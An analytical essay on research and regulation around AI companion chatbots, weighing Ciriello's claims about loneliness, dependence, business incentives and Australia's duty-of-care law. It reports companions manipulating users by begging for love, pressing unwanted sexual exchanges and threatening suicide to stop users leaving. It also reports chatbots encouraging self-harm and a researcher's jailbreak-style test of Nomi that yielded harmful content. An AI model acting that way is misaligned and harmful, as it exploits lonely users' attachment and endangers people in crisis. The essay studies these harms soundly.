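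But the survey had no comparable group of non-users. De Freitas and colleagues, who share Beauchamp's optimism about loneliness, note that such correlational studies can't separate the app's effects from differences in who chooses to use it. Scientific American describes a researcher's analysis of posts about Replika. Many users praised its support, but the app had also encouraged a user who asked about self-harm and another who asked about suicide. The company later said on a safety page that it had since retrained its models to respond more safely. Neither the 30 students nor these posts can establish how often companions prevent a crisis or make one worse.

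In a longer experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This counts against the idea that personal conversation with a chatbot reliably makes people dependent within a month. But the experiment compared different kinds of use, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

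### Loneliness and well-being over longer periods

The evidence most favourable to Ciriello's prediction comes from Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, asking every four months about loneliness and about social uses of chatbots, such as companionship or advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Those who increased their use tended to report more isolation at the next survey, so isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

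The result depends on how the researchers measured loneliness, though. Chatbot use predicted later isolation when they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection later. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys and that Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

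This doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues. A conversation could make someone feel better that day while a habit of such conversations leaves them more isolated months later, as Ciriello's companionship-alienation irony predicts. The evidence for short-term relief comes from experiments, but the evidence for later isolation rests on one question in an observational study. A long trial that randomly assigned lonely people to use a companion or go without would be a much better test.

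For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51 per cent described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Studies that rely on people's stated motives may therefore underestimate how many people treat chatbots as companions.

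People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else in the same analysis. It was wider among heavy users and among those more willing to confide in the chatbot, although confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. But among users as a whole, more intensive use went with higher well-being, so time spent with a chatbot is not a good measure of harm by itself.

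The result on confiding held when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using the chatbot, but not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship. The conversations with the most disclosure were often about emotional distress and sometimes about suicidal thoughts. Someone in crisis has more to confide and is likely to score low on well-being whatever the chatbot does.

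Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which supports the part of Ciriello's premise about who becomes attached. They found no sign that companionship use made up for a small social network, or that its link with lower well-being was stronger for isolated people. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a news article about the research, goes further, stating that users with limited networks felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but the survey questioned each person only once and so can't show a change in loneliness.

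### Grief after an update

The evidence is clearer that users can suffer when a company changes their companion. In a 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, De Freitas and his co-authors analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates (reported in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). After Replika lost its erotic role-play in 2023, the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13 to 38 per cent. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025, negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

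Among the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent of those on Replika and 15 per cent of those on ChatGPT mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers analysed language and did not assess anyone clinically, and Reddit posters aren't typical users. Still, comparing posts before and after a sudden change gives fairly good evidence that the updates caused the distress. The reaction to GPT-5 shows that people can grieve even for a general assistant that wasn't marketed to them as a partner. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. That analysis also found users mourning the model as they would a dead friend.

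Researchers disagree about what kind of bond causes this grief. According to Harvard's HBS AI Institute, De Freitas argues that attachment theory explains the bond. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, describes a study that found it rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. The difference affects what would help, since someone who has lost a comforting routine may need another routine more than grief counselling.

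De Freitas doesn't think that attachment to an AI is a problem in itself. He told Boles that it can bring a sense of security and make people more resilient, and that the danger is becoming vulnerable to what the company does. He was responding to the general worry about attachment rather than to Ciriello by name, and the two largely agree about the company's power. Contented users are vulnerable to it too. Winters told ABC News that she was comfortable having a for-profit company provide Lucas, but her happiness with him depends on Luka keeping him much as he is.

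## Business incentives, manipulation and the rules Ciriello proposes

Ciriello's fourth premise is that providers earn from attachment and so have reason to cultivate dependence. Winters's case suggests that the strength of this reason depends on what a company charges for. She paid Luka once for lifetime access, so she will never owe a renewal fee, however fond of Lucas she becomes, and her two hours of conversation a day use computing power at the company's expense.

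### From free chat to renewal

In his October 2024 essay on the sexbot industry, Ciriello predicted that users would soon pay extra to satisfy a particular desire or to have an AI wife's envy switched off. The passage is satirical, but it fits the mechanism he describes elsewhere. A lonely person starts chatting for free and grows attached, and the company then charges for romance or other extras. The user keeps paying because stopping would mean losing the companion. Everything the user confides also makes the companion better tailored to them and harder to replace.

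In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) describe how Replika and Kindroid charge for features such as better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, while Character.AI charges for memory, faster replies and chats without advertisements. They argue that these companies are really selling continuity. For example, someone who has told a companion about their dead wife has an obvious reason to pay for it to remember her.

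The evidence that attachment leads to renewal is thinner. In their 2026 survey paper, Ciriello and colleagues cite research from 2011, long before today's companions, in which intimacy predicted continued use of digital services better than usefulness did. Their own survey doesn't directly address business models and cannot show whether the users who feel closest to a companion pay more or cancel less. Companies could answer this from their billing records. When Ciriello's team approached them for an earlier study, one said it did not talk to academics and another asked for money, ABC News reported. Only Chai responded.

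Sources also differ on what companies do with intimate data. Ciriello writes in his 2024 essay that companion systems read everything users say to tailor later conversations "and, of course, ads", but he gives no evidence about the ads. Eom and colleagues think that most of the money comes from subscriptions and paid features, and that intimate data mainly stays inside the company, where it improves the models that get users to confide more. But Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90 per cent sold user data to third parties. Both accounts could be right, because a company can earn most of its money from subscriptions and also sell data. Neither shows a company using a confession to time an upgrade offer, which would be the most troubling use.

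The events of 2023 showed that users' fear of losing a companion is real. They also complicate the premise, because Luka took a paid feature away from some of its most attached customers, which a company interested only in deepening dependence would not have done. By Ciriello's own account, Luka's fear of regulators outweighed the income. The incentive to deepen dependence therefore exists, but other pressures can override it.

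### Months paid and minutes spent

A companion app company may profit from how long people subscribe or from how long they chat, but critics often treat both as "engagement."

Suppose a companion costs $10 a month and one in ten subscribers cancels each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If the company halves cancellations to one in twenty, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. Under a flat fee, longer conversations add to the company's costs but not directly to its income. The company recovers those costs only if heavy users cancel less often or buy extras.

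Advertising income, by contrast, can grow with use, because two hours of chat offer roughly twice as many chances to show an advertisement as one hour. Income from per-message fees also grows with use. Character.AI presumably earns money both from advertisements and from users who pay to avoid them.

This makes Chai's best-known statistic hard to interpret. Beauchamp, its chief executive, told ABC News that the company had more than 5 million users and that average use was 89 minutes a day, or about 45 hours a month. The average is his own claim, and a small group of very heavy users could be raising it. It also doesn't show whether Chai set out to lengthen conversations, or whether users wanted to stop and couldn't. Longer use is still worth more to a company that earns money from users' time.

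Good products also profit from retention. A newspaper makes money when readers don't cancel, but this doesn't show that it makes them dependent. Muldoon and Parke accept that a service people value can benefit both the company and its users. They think these interests conflict when deeper attachment harms the user's well-being, and they call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox, in which a developer can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to solve. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts the theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", a hope that keeps people from making choices that would improve their lives. In their version, users are promised closeness and become attached to software that cannot return it, which leaves them more dependent on the product.

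This theoretical argument establishes that companies have an opportunity to gain from such designs. Muldoon and Parke claim only that some products are designed this way. They exclude general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers, they note, have quite different financial incentives.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides better evidence of what companions actually do. The researchers interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation, so the researchers could read what the companions wrote and did not have to rely on participants' memories.

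Chen and Hiniker found companions that made the relationship more emotionally intense, claimed to need the user's care and coaxed the user to keep talking. Some begged for love or started sexual exchanges that the user didn't want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

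The chats are good evidence that companions sometimes behave manipulatively. They don't establish how often, because the study had 16 participants, whom the researchers recruited through online forums or approached because they had posted publicly about their experiences. The chats are weaker evidence that companies intend the manipulation. A company might instruct its companion to resist goodbyes, but a language model that has learned from romantic fiction and break-up scenes might also plead without being told to. Or a company might keep testing versions of its companion and retain whichever one keeps users chatting longest, which could spread pleading through the product without anyone at the company choosing it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by interviewing users, but they could with internal documents or test records.

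De Freitas and his co-authors found in experiments that manipulative farewells kept people chatting for longer but also made them more inclined to abandon the app. If that holds for established users, the same message could make money for a company that sells advertising but lose money for one that sells subscriptions. The incentive argument is therefore stronger for some business models than for others, a distinction Ciriello's essays don't make.

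Intent may matter less to the legal case than to the moral one, because a company that knows its companion chatbot sends messages threatening self-harm when users try to leave can foresee the distress, whether a person wrote those messages or the model generated them.

### The Nomi test

Ciriello's best-known case against a particular company concerns harmful content more than subscriptions. In *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (April 2025), he described how an anonymous tip led him to test Nomi, a companion made by the start-up Glimpse AI. He reported that it produced severely harmful content in under 90 minutes of conversation, within the daily limit of 50 free messages. He had passed the age check with a false birth date and a disposable email address.

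In reply to Ciriello, Nomi's developers called the test a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt", meaning an attempt to trick the model into breaking its intended limits, and argued that anyone can do this to any major language model. They described Nomi as an adults-only app and said several users had told them it saved their lives. They also complained that their request for evidence had been refused. The Conversation, which published the essay, said in a note that it had given the company a detailed summary but not a full transcript, to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

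The dispute over jailbreaking depends on how hard Ciriello had to push the chatbot, which outsiders can't judge without the transcript. But some of the company's other choices weaken its reply. It advertised "unfiltered chats" as a principle, and Google's app store rated this adults-only product as suitable from age 12. The users who credit Nomi with saving their lives may well be right, but an app that helps many people can still fail others badly.

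The case mostly concerns missing safeguards. A chatbot that showed no warmth could have produced the same material, and an affectionate companion with working filters could have refused to. Ciriello notes that Character.AI and Replika, which also simulate empathy, have at least some filters. Warmth might make harmful advice more persuasive to a user who trusts the companion, but a researcher's role-play test can't show this.

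According to the essay, Nomi's terms of service limited the company's liability for harm to US$100. A company that expects to pay almost nothing when its product hurts someone has less reason to spend money on prevention.

### What Ciriello wants governments to do

In the 2024 essay, Ciriello compared sexbots to gambling. He did not think users were entirely blameless, but he argued that the problem lies more with providers and that governments should hold them accountable. By April 2025 he was making more specific demands, including that lawmakers consider banning companions that foster emotional connections without essential safeguards, which should at least detect a mental health crisis and direct the user to professional help. He also wanted regulators to impose large fines on providers whose chatbots incite illegal acts, and to shut down repeat offenders. These proposals fall well short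 of banning all companions, which Ciriello wrote are here to stay and can enrich people's lives under enforceable standards.

The 2026 survey paper shifts the emphasis from dangerous content to design. Ciriello and colleagues call for safeguards against manipulative design and for duty-of-care obligations, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. They also suggest that companies adapt sign-up, customisation and safeguards to users' different attachment styles. This is risky because a company would have to identify avoidant or ambivalent users to protect them differently, and its sales department could then target customers it knows to be lonely and wary of other people. The proposal would make sense only alongside a rule against using intimate information to sell upgrades.

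The earlier proposals would do little about the incentive that Ciriello criticises. Nomi could have detected every crisis and still had its companions plead with everyone else not to leave. A ban on advertising "genuine empathy" would deal with false claims, but an informed user who can't give the companion up would be no better off. Measures aimed at the business itself would have to go further:

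- **Design audits** could check how a companion responds when a user says goodbye or tries to cancel. They would catch the behaviour that Chen and Hiniker describe whether or not anyone intended it.
- **Friction in long sessions**, such as an enforced pause, would mainly affect companies that earn from time. For a flat-fee app, easy cancellation probably matters more.
- **Public or non-profit companions** would have no subscribers to hold on to. Someone would have to fund them, though, and people could become just as attached to them.

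Regulators have some experience with businesses of this kind. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, which used "someone likes you" notifications to get people to subscribe. A US Federal Trade Commission order restricted the company's deceptive advertising and made it simplify cancellation, which the Commission could do without defining love.

Shutting down repeat offenders is the hardest of Ciriello's proposals to reconcile with his own evidence. Closing an app would take companions away from all its users, including those it had not harmed, and he saw in 2023 how users reacted to a much smaller loss. A regulator could make the closure easier on users by requiring notice and a way to keep old conversations. It could also fine the company first, as the order of his proposals implies.

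Some users also want a middle course. The 20 long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed rejected both prohibition and deregulation, and some felt stigmatised by safety mechanisms that companies had introduced to protect them. The researchers found that recognising a risk did not stop people using a companion, so they doubt that warnings and disclosures are enough. They were criticising current policy in general, not Ciriello, whose proposals rely little on warnings. Their doubt applies more to Beauchamp, who suggested disclaimers that "the AI isn't real" as one step Chai could take. It also applies to the part of California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, that relies on disclosure and on reminders to minors to take a break. The law also requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which is close to what Ciriello calls an essential safeguard.

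### Australia's duty of care

Australia, Ciriello's own country, has since adopted a duty of care, though it was not written mainly with companions in mind. The government released a draft on 8 September 2026. The accompanying media release, Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), gave most prominence to users' control over social media algorithms. Chatbots became prominent in late October, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told parliamentarians that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call".

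On 28 October the House of Representatives passed the bill with an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment added to the bill's list of harms any chatbot behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence" on the chatbot as a substitute for other people. The clause is much narrower than some headlines implied. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* described a ban on chatbots that seek intimacy with users and left out that the clause concerns children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* makes clear that the clause doesn't stop children from using chatbots.

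Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, after the government agreed with the Greens to add a right for individuals to sue. Companies that breach the law face fines of A$109 million or up to 5 per cent of global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The reported Senate deal did not concern the chatbot clause.

That clause comes close to Ciriello's companionship-alienation irony, since it targets dependence that displaces relationships with other people. But it protects only children, and most of the users he has studied are adults. It could also be difficult to enforce. If a regulator had to prove that a companion had displaced a child's friendships, it would face the same problem of cause and effect as the research on loneliness. The words "encourages or fosters" may make enforcement easier by letting the regulator rely on what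 the companion wrote. A chatbot that tells a child to stay in and talk instead of seeing friends has arguably encouraged dependence, whatever the child then does.

Adults might gain more from the rest of the law. Companies must include "addictive tools" in annual risk assessments, a requirement closer to Ciriello's complaint about engagement-driven design than the intimacy clause. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), considered design features that negatively affect behaviour and whether standards should differ for children and adults. It is less clear whether an adult could sue the maker of a companion. Information Age includes AI among the services that people could claim against, but the law lecturer Tina Popa, quoted in So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*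 (2026), describes a right to sue social media companies.

The law's critics have objected to its breadth rather than to Ciriello or the chatbot clause in particular. The opposition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, called it vague and said that it relies on "undefined concepts of harm". The opposition had already objected to the power the September draft would give politicians over lawful speech, in the Liberal Party of Australia's statement *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. US officials also raised free speech concerns and warned against rigid design requirements for every platform, according to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The charge of vagueness partly applies to the chatbot clause too, because researchers still measure emotional dependence in different ways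 and a company would have to guess which measure a court would follow.

One advantage of a broad duty is that it can cover harms that more precise rules miss. Eom and colleagues observe that companions affect mental health without counting as medical devices, and foster dependence like that of social media without counting as social media. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Hong Wu argues that the EU's rules protect rights and regulate products, and that neither approach suits the harms of companions that people use for emotional support. These harms may build up over months without any single message that a regulator could call illegal. A duty of care can cover such gradual harm, provided that someone can show the company should have foreseen it.

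Regulators would need to know what happens to users over time, but companies hold most of the records. The Australian bill contains schemes to give researchers access to data. If these extend to companion apps, researchers could check whether the most attached users are the ones who keep paying, which Ciriello could not find out by asking.
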